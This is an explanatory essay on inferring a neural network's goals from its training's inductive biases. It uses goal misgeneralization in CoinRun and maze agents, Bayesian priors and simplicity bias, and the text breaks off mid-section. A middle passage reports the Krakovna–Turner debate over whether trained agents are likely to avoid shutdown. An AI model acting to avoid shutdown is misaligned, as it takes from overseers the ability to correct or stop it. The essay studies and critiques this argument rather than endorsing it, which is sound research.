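# Inferring a neural network's goals from the inductive biases of its training

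## Why attributing a goal requires a prior over generalizations

To train a neural network, engineers choose an architecture, initial parameter values, an optimizer, and the training data and its order. The optimizer then adjusts the parameters until the outputs score well. This whole procedure is the *learner*. It produces a *function*, the complete mapping from inputs to outputs, including inputs that never occurred in training. For an agent, a system that acts in an environment, this function is the *policy*, which maps observations to actions.

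People often describe trained neural networks as having goals, because "it is trying to win" is a short description that yields many predictions. Call someone who ascribes a goal to a network in order to explain or predict its behaviour an *attributor*. Training scores the network only on training inputs, and usually several goals would each have produced the behaviour that training rewarded. These *training-compatible goals* can lead to quite different behaviour on other inputs, so the attributor faces what philosophers of science call the underdetermination of theory by evidence. But a neural network is produced by a known training procedure, which may itself favour some ways of generalizing over others.

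### The CoinRun experiment

The standard illustration is CoinRun, a video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced to measure how well agents cope with levels they have not met before. Reinforcement learning adjusts an agent's policy to raise a numerical reward. The character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. The level ends if the character touches an obstacle or 1,000 time steps pass, and only the coin brings reward.

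In this layout, the agent gets the coin exactly when it reaches the right-hand end. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the end. They then tested it on new levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully and ran to the right-hand end, collecting the coin only when it happened to run into it.

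Later replications give a sense of how accidental those successes were. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained CoinRun agents with a different algorithm, averaged over ten random seeds, and then made the coin invisible. The agents' reward barely changed. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, found that their retrained agent got the displaced coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, which sounds respectable until one sees that a script cycling at random between three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. (The paper promotes a company's own remedy, and it scores outcomes differently from the original experiment, but the comparison between agent and script depends on neither.)

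Koch and colleagues also varied the training levels, placing the coin at random in 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10% of them. They counted how often the agent died or got stuck separately from how often it reached the end of the level without the coin. The second kind of failure became rarer as the share of levels with randomly placed coins grew, and 2% was enough for a large improvement. In the replication by Shah and colleagues, agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level later collected coins placed anywhere in it. So the network could have learned to seek coins, but in the original training levels, seeking the coin and heading for the end of the level led to the same behavior.

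Even "go right" could describe more than one goal. An agent might be heading for the end wall or just moving right, and its behavior in an ordinary level doesn't distinguish the two. When Koch and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent passed through it all 114 times it reached it. But the critic, which estimates future reward and guides the policy's training, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those values. The policy and the critic had learned different generalizations from the same training run.

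This founding experiment is valuable because it isolates the problem cleanly. It used a small network trained from scratch on a game, so it is poor evidence about how large pretrained models behave now or how often they fail in this way. Shah and colleagues warn that many of their own examples were built to display the failure and are therefore weak evidence of how often it occurs.

The failure has a name, *goal misgeneralization*: competent pursuit, in new situations, of a goal other than the intended one that fitted training equally well. Write R for the intended reward, R′ for some other reward, and π^R for a policy that maximizes R. In the notation of Armstrong and colleagues, an agent with policy π misgeneralizes its goal when

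- in the training environments, π ≈ π^R′ ≈ π^R;
- in the new environments, π ≈ π^R′, while π^R does something else.

Shah and colleagues add that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, since otherwise the failure is one of capability.

### Every behaviour maximizes some utility function

One objection to saying that an agent pursues a goal is that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, so describing a system as maximizing one gives no information about it. We can call this the vacuity objection. Given a policy π, let U assign 1 to every history in which each action is the one π would have taken, and 0 to every other history. Then π obtains the highest possible utility with certainty. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* uses the same device, with a utility function that rates the observed history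 above all others. A companion essay, AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, applies it to a creature that only twitches on the ground, and notes that the observation is older than the debate in which Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made it prominent.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out Shah's argument as two premises: any behaviour maximizes some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. The first premise applies to every object, even a bottle cap. Maximizing some utility function therefore does not make a system goal-directed.

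In CoinRun, the goal of doing exactly what this network does fits the training levels perfectly, and it will fit the test levels just as well whether the agent takes the coin or runs past it. This goal can't be used to predict the agent's behavior, because nobody can write down the utility function until they know what the agent will do. The *Comment* likens it to explaining an event by saying that a witch did it.

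### Prediction as the test

Shah answers by asking what a goal attribution predicts. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* he imagines two programs that play noughts and crosses. One takes the rules and the position as input and runs the minimax algorithm, which searches the possible continuations for the move that guarantees the best result against best play. The other looks up its move in a giant table that covers every position. They play identically, so ordinary games can't distinguish them. If the rules are reversed so that whoever gets three in a row loses, the minimax program still plays optimally, but the table still gives moves suited to the old game and loses to any half-competent opponent.

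"Trying to win" was therefore an informative description of the minimax player but a misleading one of the table. More generally, Shah considers a system goal-directed if, for some goal, one can predict its behaviour in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve that goal. This *predictive criterion* rules out the made-to-measure utility function, which predicts nothing in advance. Shah also wants "human well-being" to count as a goal and "follow this particular policy" not to, but he says he does not know how to draw that line in theory.

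Koch and colleagues use a similar test, based on an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They credit an agent with an objective when describing it as pursuing that objective helps to predict it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites a formal version by MacDermott and colleagues, which measures goal-directedness by how well posited utility functions predict behaviour. It also cites a criticism by Rajcic and Søgaard that such behavioural methods falter when goals are underspecified.

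One attempt to solve the problem Shah left open uses compression. The *Comment* defines a system as goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as maximizing expected utility. The twitching robot is not goal-directed by this definition, because a program that repeatedly prints "twitch" is shorter than one that models the world and then looks up which twitch the robot's peculiar utility function favours. Program length depends on the choice of programming language, but only up to an additive constant. This constant is unlikely to affect a comparison between the robot and a chess engine, but it could easily exceed the difference in length between two short descriptions such as "get the coin" and "go right". Favouring short programs is also already a prior, and it depends on the language chosen by whoever is attributing the goal.

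### What the criterion cannot supply

The noughts and crosses example is helpful partly because the reader knows how both programs work. Someone attributing a goal to a trained network usually has only a record of its behaviour and some knowledge of how it was made. They can use the predictive criterion to judge an attribution after the coin moves, but not to choose beforehand between two attributions that have made the same predictions so far.

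Bayes' rule makes the point exactly. Let D be the behaviour observed in training levels. Then

P(coin | D) / P(right | D) = [P(D | coin) / P(D | right)] × [P(coin) / P(right)].

Both goals make the observed behaviour equally likely, so the first factor on the right is 1 and the evidence doesn't change the odds. Observing another million levels of the same kind wouldn't change them either. Any confidence an attributor has in one goal over the other therefore comes entirely from the prior.

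Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that work backwards from behaviour to a reward function that would explain it. Defining a system's goal as whatever "perfect" inverse reinforcement learning would recover does not settle what the goal is, because "perfect" does not specify whether the method may assume that the agent acts optimally, what counts as an available action, or how to choose between reward functions that are equally good on the training data.

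Such ties are easy to produce. Shah and colleagues describe an assistant that learns to book flights by fitting three weights, for cost, number of stops and flying at night, to a customer's past choices. In both training cases, the customer picks a non-stop night flight over two flights with one stop each. Her true weights are (−1, −5, −3), so she dislikes all three features, stops most of all. In the first case, her chosen flight scores −10 under these weights and the alternatives score −12 and −13. But the weights (1, −5, 2) reproduce her choices equally well, and in the first case they give her flight 9 and the alternatives 1 and 3. Given a choice between a cheap day flight and an expensive night flight, both non-stop, an assistant with the second set of weights will book the expensive one.

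The prior also matters when the candidate goals don't fit the training data equally well. In another of their examples, an agent collects apples for reward while monsters chase it, and can pick up shields for protection. It trains on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters are almost always present. In test episodes of 200 steps, it keeps collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters are gone. Training did contain evidence against valuing shields for themselves, since shields never brought any reward, but too little to matter much. When the evidence is this weak, the prior still largely determines how the agent generalizes.

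Formal definitions of goal-directedness also need such a prior. In the later version of their paper, Koch and colleagues compare the probability of a trajectory under a mixture of goal-seeking agents with its probability under a mixture of "devices", which are simple rules from input to output. This works well in a small grid world. A policy that reliably walks to the place where the goal used to be counts as an agent with probability 0.9999, while one that has memorized a single route and does badly off it counts as an agent with probability 0.0674. But the calculation requires a weight for every possible goal. The team could weight all candidates equally in the grid world, but they acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is hard to define in general.

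*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on what an agent will do in new environments, and presents them as a theoretical limit on prediction from behavioural data alone. The bounds rely on a substantial assumption that makes the attributor's task easier, which is that an internal model of the world guides the agent. An attributor who wants a narrower prediction still needs information beyond behaviour, such as a prior over generalizations.

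### Inductive bias

The CoinRun agent went right, so something broke the tie. An *inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner more likely to produce one function than another when both fit the training data. Shah and colleagues describe two settings of a network's parameters that score equally well in training but differ in the test. Which one training produces depends on the inductive biases and on random effects such as the initial parameter values.

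When two goals fit the training environment equally well, that fact alone does not determine which one the network will learn. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals *may* yield an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere. Saying much more than "may" requires knowledge of the learner. Koch and colleagues guess that the CoinRun agent learns to "go right" because this is such a simple pattern of actions. They also list other features that could favour a substitute goal, such as bringing feedback more often than the true reward does. Their experiment did not test these hypotheses individually.

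*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy model to show that training can systematically favour one of two policies that earn equal reward. Suppose an agent is a mixture of fixed policies with weights w_i, that policy i earns average reward r_i in training, and that training adjusts only the weights, through a softmax over parameters η_i. The mixture's reward is J = Σ w_i r_i, and gradient ascent moves each parameter at the rate w_i(r_i − J). If policies i and j both earn the maximum reward r*, the difference between their parameters, η_i − η_j, changes at the rate (w_i − w_j)(r* − J). As long as some weaker policy keeps J below r*, this rate is positive whenever w_i is larger than w_j, so the policy that starts ahead pulls further ahead. If "get the coin" and "go right" were two such policies, their starting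 weights would determine which came to dominate. The model is a simplification, since real networks do not consist of fixed policies with adjustable weights.

Two maze experiments suggest that an attributor should be cautious about guessing a learner's bias by introspection. Koch and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow gem and then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It went for the star, generalizing by colour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, also trained agents with convolutional networks to reach coloured shapes in mazes, and found that shape tended to matter more than colour. An attributor who assumed that agents naturally favour one of these features would have been wrong about the agents in one of the experiments.

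Brown and Young tested agents from more than 100 training pipelines in 276 environments, each with a different pair of objects, and aimed to predict an agent's preferences from its training pipeline alone. The preferences were orderly enough for goal descriptions to be useful. After fitting one score per object to three quarters of the pairs, they could predict the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the rest. But they fitted those scores to behaviour in new environments, and predicting that behaviour before observing any of it requires reasoning from the training.

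### The extrapolation gap and the decomposition gap

So far, the uncertainty has been about which function the network computes. Nobody knows in advance whether it will run past a coin in the middle of a level, because the training data do not determine its behaviour there. Observing the network in levels where the coin has been moved would close this *extrapolation gap* for those levels.

Suppose an attributor knew the network's complete function, meaning what it does in every possible level. The attributor could say that the network wants to reach the right-hand side, or that it wants the coin and believes, whatever the screen shows, that coins are always at the far right. These two accounts agree about every action in every level, but they divide the function differently into a goal and a *planner*, the assumed procedure, rational or not, that turns a goal into behaviour. No further observation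 of behaviour can close this *decomposition gap*. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that researchers are often unsure of a system's beliefs and its goals at once, which leaves attributions of either very underdetermined. There are theorems on how bad this gets when the planner is unknown, and they apply to the case where the whole function is given.

The proposal for the extrapolation gap is that an attributor should take the prior over generalizations from the learner, giving each function that fits the training data the probability that the learner's training recipe would produce it. The attributor should then ascribe the goal that best predicts the functions this *matched prior* makes likely, regardless of how natural that goal seems to the attributor. For CoinRun, that means finding what share of training runs, over random seeds, produce an agent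 that goes right and what share produce one that goes for the coin.

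## What it means to match the attributor's prior to the learner

An attributor can treat the shares of training runs that yield each kind of agent as a probability distribution and calculate how much worse forecasts based on a different distribution would be.

### The learner's distribution

Let S be the training data and f a function the network could compute. The *learner's distribution*, p(f | S), is the probability that the training recipe, run on S with a random seed, yields f. Mingard (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, studies this quantity for overparameterized networks, which have more parameters than they need to fit their data. The networks are trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a variant of it, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on small random batches of data.

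The seed sets the initial parameter values and the order of the data. In reinforcement learning, it also affects the agent's early actions, which influence what the agent sees next, so S has to mean the training environment rather than a fixed list of examples. The definition holds the rest of the training recipe constant. A different architecture or learning rate can give a different p even if S stays the same.

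The attributor's distribution, q(f | S), is the probability the attributor gives each of the same functions before testing the network. The prior is matched when q is equal or close to p. This doesn't require listing functions one by one, because an attributor usually cares about a few kinds of behaviour, and the probability of each kind is the sum of the probabilities of all the functions that show it. An attributor who only wants to know how often agents will take a displaced coin can match p on that point and be wrong about much else.

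### What a mismatch costs

Log loss is a standard way to score probabilistic forecasts. If the attributor gave probability q to what actually happened, the loss is log₂(1/q) bits. It is 0 for an outcome the attributor was certain of and 1 for an outcome given 50%, and it grows without limit as q approaches 0. Averaged over training runs, the loss splits into two parts:

Σ p(f | S) log₂[1/q(f | S)] = Σ p(f | S) log₂[1/p(f | S)] + Σ p(f | S) log₂[p(f | S)/q(f | S)].

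The sum just after the equals sign is the entropy of p, which measures how unpredictable the recipe's outcome is. The last sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of p from q, which is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. Matching q to p therefore removes the divergence but not the entropy.

Suppose retraining a CoinRun agent yields a "go right" policy 70% of the time, "get the coin" 25% and a "mixed" policy 5%. Three attributors forecast what the next agent will do.

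| Attributor | "Go right" | "Get the coin" | "Mixed" | Expected loss per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 70% | 25% | 5% | 1.08 bits |
| Uniform | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.58 bits |
| Confident in the coin | 5% | 90% | 5% | 3.28 bits |

The matched attributor's loss is the entropy of p, which is 0.36 + 0.50 + 0.22 = 1.08 bits, with one term for each outcome. The uniform attributor loses about half a bit more. The attributor who is confident in the coin does worst by far, and nearly all of its loss comes from the 70% of agents that go right, which contribute 3.03 bits. Its confidence may have seemed justified, since the designers did reward the coin.

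The matched attributor's single best guess is still "go right", which is wrong for three agents in ten. No other prior would do better on average. Improving on it requires information about the particular agent, and a single test can provide a lot. Suppose that mixed agents take half of all displaced coins, that coin-seeking agents take every one, and that the new agent runs straight past a coin in its first test level. The matched attributor now gives "go right" a probability of 97%. The other two attributors give it 67%, because each started with equal probabilities for "go right" and "mixed". One level therefore corrects most of the error caused by false confidence in the coin. Matching is thus most useful when the attributor has to predict behaviour before seeing anything like it, for instance because the situation is too rare or too dangerous to stage.

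### A uniform prior over training-compatible goals

A uniform prior may seem cautious when the attributor knows nothing about the learner. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, use one to argue that a trained agent is likely to avoid shutdown. They define the training-compatible goal set as all reward functions for which the trained agent always takes the best available action in training. They assume that the agent has learned a goal and that this goal is drawn uniformly at random from that set. They list both assumptions among the simplifications they would like later work to relax.

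The agent is then in a new state from which it cannot reach any state it visited in training. One action shuts it down, which leads to a terminal state that gives its reward once. Other actions lead to recurrent states, which the agent can revisit repeatedly. All rewards are zero or positive, and the agent cares a good deal about the future. For example, if it values each step's reward at 0.9 times the previous step's, a state it can reach in one step and then stay in is worth ten times as much as a terminal state with the same reward.

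If shutdown is the best choice under a training-compatible goal, the terminal state must have a higher reward than any of these recurrent states, or the agent would do better by going to one of them. Swapping the terminal state's reward with that of a recurrent state gives a new goal under which shutdown is no longer the best choice. The new goal is still training-compatible, because the swap changes nothing in the training states. If there are n suitable recurrent states, each goal that favours shutdown yields n goals that favour avoiding it, and no two goals that favour shutdown yield the same one. *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a theorem which implies that at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in the set therefore favour avoiding shutdown, or at least 90% if there are nine such states.

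Alex Turner, one of the two people who proved that theorem, objected to this use of it in a public exchange with Krakovna. He argued that a uniform draw gives almost no probability to how trained agents behave in new situations, and cited as evidence an agent trained to find cheese in mazes.

The maze task is based on a 2019 suggestion by Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, according to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). A mouse moves through randomly generated mazes and gets a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese and nothing for any other action. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the later version of the study by Koch and colleagues, one agent trained with the cheese always in the top-right corner. When the cheese appeared elsewhere after training, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

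Turner's example was a different agent from the same family, one he had helped study. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes a network with 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 squares of the maze, but in testing it could be anywhere. The team examined about 5,000 mazes with a "decision square", where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner split. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. In others it went to the corner, and in a few it went to neither.

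Turner pointed out that training constrains a compatible goal only in the training mazes. A goal could reward cheese in every training maze and only the bottom-left square in all other mazes. In those other mazes, the vast majority of training-compatible goals would send the mouse neither to the cheese nor to the top right.

Suppose that a test maze has 100 open squares and that, under the uniform draw, each is equally likely to be the one the mouse prefers. The attributor loses log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits on that maze, wherever the mouse goes. It loses just as much on the next maze, because a uniform draw sets the rewards of unseen states independently of one another. Even after watching the mouse head for the corner in a thousand test mazes, the attributor would still assign equal probability to every open square in the next one. The uniform attributor in the CoinRun example lost only 1.58 bits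 because someone had already narrowed the possibilities to three plausible ones.

Turner hypothesized that a policy develops motivations related to obvious correlates of its past rewards. Before seeing how the mouse behaved in new mazes, he registered a prediction that it would tend to go to the top-right 5×5 region and search for cheese more strongly once there. He correctly identified two things that attracted the mouse, which the uniform draw could not have done. The prediction was still fairly loose. Turner reported it without probabilities, so its log loss can't be calculated, and in mazes that forced a choice between the cheese and the top-right region, the mouse reached the cheese more often than not.

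Mini and colleagues used three distances to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese: from the cheese to the top-right corner, from the decision square to the cheese in a straight line, and from the decision square to the cheese in steps. Their predictions were right in 82.4% of held-out mazes, against 71.4% for always predicting that it would reach the cheese. But they had fitted this model to the agent's behaviour in other test mazes, so it describes one network after the fact and could not have served as a prior. The model also shows that the label "mixed" gives an attributor little information, because the mouse's choices followed a pattern, and predicting them required knowing the layout of the maze.

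Turner also doubted that the learned tendencies belong in the training-compatible set. Reaching the 5×5 region earned no reward unless the mouse found the cheese there, so a mouse that wanted only to be in that region would have failed in many training mazes. Yet the network learned something like that tendency, among others. Turner did not deny that someone could construct a reward function that makes the mouse's whole behaviour optimal, just as any behaviour can be shown to maximize some utility function. His question was how much probability the uniform assumption had given to the observed behaviour beforehand.

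Krakovna agreed that the training-compatible set does not predict how a network generalizes, at least when the new situations share no states with training. She claimed only that an attributor who cannot tell which goal an agent has learned may still be able to predict that it will avoid shutdown, if most of the candidate goals favour doing so. She thought the kind of motivations Turner described might well have the same effect. She also complained that it was hard to tell whether his hypothesis conflicted with hers, because he had not defined "motivations". Turner answered that people could at least check his prediction. He accepted her distinction between predicting generalization and predicting power-seeking, but repeated his objection that the maze results make the uniform assumption less credible, which weakens any argument for power-seeking that rests on it. He still considered power-seeking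 reasonably likely on other grounds.

Krakovna is right that an attributor can be unsure of an agent's goal and still be confident about something most candidate goals have in common. But her theorem counts all goals equally, and a learner may not give them equal probability. Suppose the learner gives each swapped goal at least 1/k of the probability of the goal it came from. The same counting argument then shows that the agent avoids shutdown with probability at least n/(n + k), where n is the number of recurrent states. With n = 1,000 and k = 100, this lower bound is still about 91%.

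A preference for short descriptions could weaken the guarantee much more. Specifying which of n states received the terminal state's reward takes about log₂ n extra bits. If the learner halves a goal's probability for every extra bit, each swapped goal is about n times less likely than the original. So k is about n, and the guarantee drops to one half, however many recurrent states there are. This is only a lower bound, so the true probability could be higher, but the theorem would no longer give much reason to expect that.

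The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, criticises an earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues for a related problem, which he calls "designer neutrality". The theorem assumes very little about the people who build an AI system, whereas a forecast should depend on the design choices they are likely to make. Krakovna and Kramar do account for the agent's behaviour in training, but their prior is just as neutral outside the training states.

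### Where the learner's prior resides

An attributor who wants to replace the uniform prior with the learner's own will not find the learner's prior written down anywhere. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) observe in *Exactness at Inference* that the data do not determine which parameter setting the learner reaches when several fit the training set exactly. That depends on the architecture, any symmetries the designers built in, the optimizer's tendency to favour some solutions over others, the scale of the initial parameters and the stopping rule.

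Rocha and colleagues contrast this with programs that search for a formula or logical rule built from a fixed list of basic operations. Anyone can read that list, dispute it or replace it. A neural network also has a prior, but it is "distributed across design choices with no single object to point at". Rocha and colleagues favour symbolic methods, so they have a stake in the contrast, but this does not affect their point about where a network's prior is located.

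The data still strongly affect p, because they determine which functions fit and how much reward the others miss. In the maze task, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and its successors varied the region where the cheese could appear. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) uses regions of size 1 to 10 and notes that agents become more likely to seek the cheese itself as the region grows. An attributor who had measured p for the smallest region would therefore forecast poorly for the largest. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses its own version of the task, with mazes of a fixed size and a simpler way of placing walls. This is a different recipe, so an attributor can't assume that its p is the same.

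The most direct way to estimate p is to run the recipe repeatedly and count the outcomes. Suppose that ten runs of the invented CoinRun recipe give eight agents that go right, two that get the coin and none that are mixed. An attributor who uses these raw frequencies gives "mixed" a probability of zero and will suffer an infinite loss when a mixed agent appears. A standard remedy is to add one imaginary run of each kind, which gives 69%, 23% and 8%. The expected loss is then 1.09 bits, only slightly more than if the attributor knew p exactly.

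Ten runs can be enough when there are only a few outcomes and none is very rare, but they don't help with a rare, disastrous outcome. If each run has a 1% chance of producing a dangerous agent, a team that trains a hundred agents still has a 37% chance of seeing none. For a very large network, developers may be able to afford only one full training run. The attributor then has to infer p from smaller networks or from a theory of how training works, and both methods require assumptions that counting outcomes would have avoided.

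### Explanation or calibration

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The log-loss argument for matching would apply equally well to forecasts of rain, so a matched prior may explain nothing about neural networks and just restate the advice to use accurate probabilities.

There is a good case for this deflationary view. An attributor who gets p by retraining can predict the next agent without knowing why agents go right, just as an insurer can set premiums from a table of death rates without knowing why anyone dies. The attributor can't learn p from the advice to match it. A frequency of 70% also doesn't explain why this agent went right when another seed would have produced one that went for the coin, and the measured frequencies don't cover a training recipe that nobody has run.

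The best case for calling it an explanation comes from work that tries to derive p from something other than the results of training. In addition to the learner's distribution, Mingard defines the probability that a network computes f if one picks its parameters at random and keeps only the settings that fit S. This second quantity involves no gradient descent, but Mingard reports that it largely determines how often SGD finds each function. Mingard concludes that the "primary explanation" of why overparameterized networks generalize well is the map from parameters to functions, in which some functions correspond to far more parameter settings than others.

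If a similar result held for the CoinRun agent, "go right" would be common because a large share of the parameter settings that fit the training levels implement it. That would help explain the 70%, and an attributor could use it to predict how the percentage would change under a different architecture. However, Mingard finds smaller differences that depend on settings such as batch size, learning rate and optimizer. The networks also learned from fixed training sets, whereas an agent's behaviour affects the data it receives.

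The deflationary view seems right that matching requires only calibration, which an attributor can achieve without understanding the learner. A matched prior becomes explanatory when the attributor can work out p, at least roughly, from facts about the recipe. The attributor can test this ability by changing one design choice, forecasting how the frequencies will shift, and then training the agents. Turner's prediction about the maze agent was a modest success of this kind, since he used the cheese's location in training to predict what would attract the mouse later. But he forecast the behaviour of only one network from one recipe, and a serious test would need numerical forecasts for many networks and recipes.

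## Which functions neural networks favour before training

An attributor can learn something about a training recipe before anyone runs it, because the architecture and the distribution of initial parameter values already make some functions much more likely than others. Researchers have measured how large these differences are.

### Drawing networks at random

For a given architecture, each setting of the parameters determines one function, though many settings can produce the same function. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, call this correspondence the *parameter-function map*. To estimate how common each function is before the network sees any training data, one repeatedly draws parameter values at random and records which function the network computes. The share of draws that yield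 a function f estimates its prior probability, P(f).

This method works only if functions appear more than once, so Valle Pérez and colleagues used a very small network. It has seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 units, and a single output of 0 or 1. Its units use the ReLU activation function, so each outputs the sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations of inputs, so a function is a list of 128 outputs, and there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. The network can express almost all of them.

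When Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions from most to least common in ten billion draws, the probability of the function at rank r was close to 1/(88.7r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸. By this formula, the most common function takes about 1% of all draws. If every function were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. If the formula holds down to the last rank, P(f) varies by about 39 orders of magnitude, although a sample of ten billion can only confirm the upper part of that range.

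### The simplicity-bias bound

The common functions turned out to have short descriptions. Valle Pérez and colleagues had expected this because of a bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived for input-output maps in general. Applied to networks, it is

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b).

Here K̃(f) is an estimate of the Kolmogorov complexity of f, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the function's complete list of answers. No algorithm can compute the exact value for every function, so the team used a substitute based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which gives low values to strings of answers with recurring patterns. The constants a and b depend on the map but not on f. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have, and 20 extra bits reduce it by a factor of about a million.

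The bound applies when the map is simple compared with the functions it produces and many parameter settings lead to the same function. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that neural networks meet these conditions. Because the bound is an upper limit, a simple function can still be improbable, but related results imply that a randomly drawn function will usually have a probability fairly close to its limit on a logarithmic scale. The theory describes the form a bias would take but doesn't prove that any particular map is biased, so the case that networks are biased depends on experiments like the one with seven inputs.

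Functions that were more complex by other measures, such as the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, were also less probable, though these measures were only roughly consistent with one another. In a larger test, the team drew random parameters for a four-layer convolutional network and recorded how it labelled 1,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Simpler labellings were again more probable. These results concern particular measures of simplicity, and *Solomonoff induction* (2026) notes that every predictor has a simplicity bias under *some* measure of description length.

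### Weakening the bias

A network could have a simplicity bias but perform well on new data for some other reason. One way to test this is to change the bias and see whether performance changes with it. That is hard with ReLU networks because their prior barely changes with the initial parameter distribution. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) made this test possible by replacing ReLU with tanh, an S-shaped activation function.

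With tanh activations, the bias towards simple functions depends on σ_w, the standard deviation of the initial weights. At σ_w = 1, the prior resembles that of a ReLU network. As σ_w increases, the bias weakens and the network moves from an ordered regime into a chaotic one, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer.

Mingard and colleagues again used functions of seven binary inputs, this time with networks of ten layers of 40 units each. They trained the network on a target function's values for 64 of the 128 possible inputs until it made no errors, then tested it on the other 64, repeating this from 1,000 random starting points. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set perfectly, so picking one uniformly at random would do no better than chance on the test inputs. On simple targets, networks with σ_w = 1 made far fewer test errors than the chaotic networks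 with σ_w = 8. The function that the σ_w = 1 networks learned most often was typically simpler than the target, while the chaotic networks usually learned functions more complex than the target. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets.

The chaotic network still had a strong simplicity bias by ordinary standards. Mingard and colleagues estimate that its simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But this bias was too weak to outweigh the greater number of complex functions, since the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If P(f) falls as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and each level of complexity has about the same total probability. The team found a nearly flat distribution of this kind at σ_w = 1. If P(f) instead falls as 2^(−0.9K), the total probability at each level grows as 2^(0.1K). Functions that are 100 bits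 more complex are then about 1,000 times as probable in total, even though each one is far less probable than a simpler function.

### Predicting what trained networks compute

Mingard and colleagues then used the prior to predict the results of training. They applied Bayes' rule to the functions, ruling out those that don't fit the training set perfectly and leaving the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged.

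To check this against real training runs, the team averaged over training sets of size m. They approximated the chance that a function fits such a set as (1 − ε)^m, where ε is the share of all inputs on which the function disagrees with the target. By this formula, a function with five errors in 128 inputs would fit a set of 64 about 8% of the time. There are too many functions to treat individually, so the team grouped them by complexity. For each complexity level K, they averaged (1 − ε)^m over the five functions closest to the target and multiplied that average by the prior probability P(K). They then rescaled these products to add up to 1 and used them to predict how complex the trained network's function will be.

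They compared these forecasts with networks trained by a variant of stochastic gradient descent, using 1,000 combinations of starting point and training set. The comparison covered three targets, several training-set sizes and both values of σ_w. The forecasts reproduced the main patterns. With more data, the learned functions clustered more closely around the target's complexity, and the chaotic networks still produced more complex functions than the others. Averaging over one or fifty functions at each level, instead of five, made little difference.

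This is good evidence that the prior influences what networks learn, since changing σ_w shifted the forecast and the outcome in the same way. But the forecast gives only the complexity of the learned function. An attributor would need to know which of the many functions of that complexity the network will compute, because two equally complex functions can behave very differently on a new input. The calculation also uses the target's outputs on all 128 inputs, including those outside the training set.

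The evidence is less direct for larger networks. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits from MNIST and photographs from CIFAR-10, but these networks were too large for the full Bayesian calculation. Increasing σ_w or adding layers led to more errors on test images, and in the digit networks a larger σ_w also made complex functions more probable before training. When the team corrupted a quarter or half of the digits' training labels, the target became more complex and the advantage of the more strongly biased networks shrank. The team treats the match between the Bayesian calculation and gradient descent as a first approximation, and expects the optimizer to contribute further biases, particularly in large models such as GPT-4.

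### Tasks where simplicity hurts

If the bias depends on the activation function, engineers can change the bias by choosing a different function. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, searched for the best activation function for each of more than 20 datasets. They represented each function as about 50 points joined by straight lines, and adjusted the heights of the points. An inner loop trained a network from scratch with the heights fixed, and an outer loop changed them to improve performance on data the network had not trained on. Each round started from new random weights, so that the function would not be tuned to one set of initial weights.

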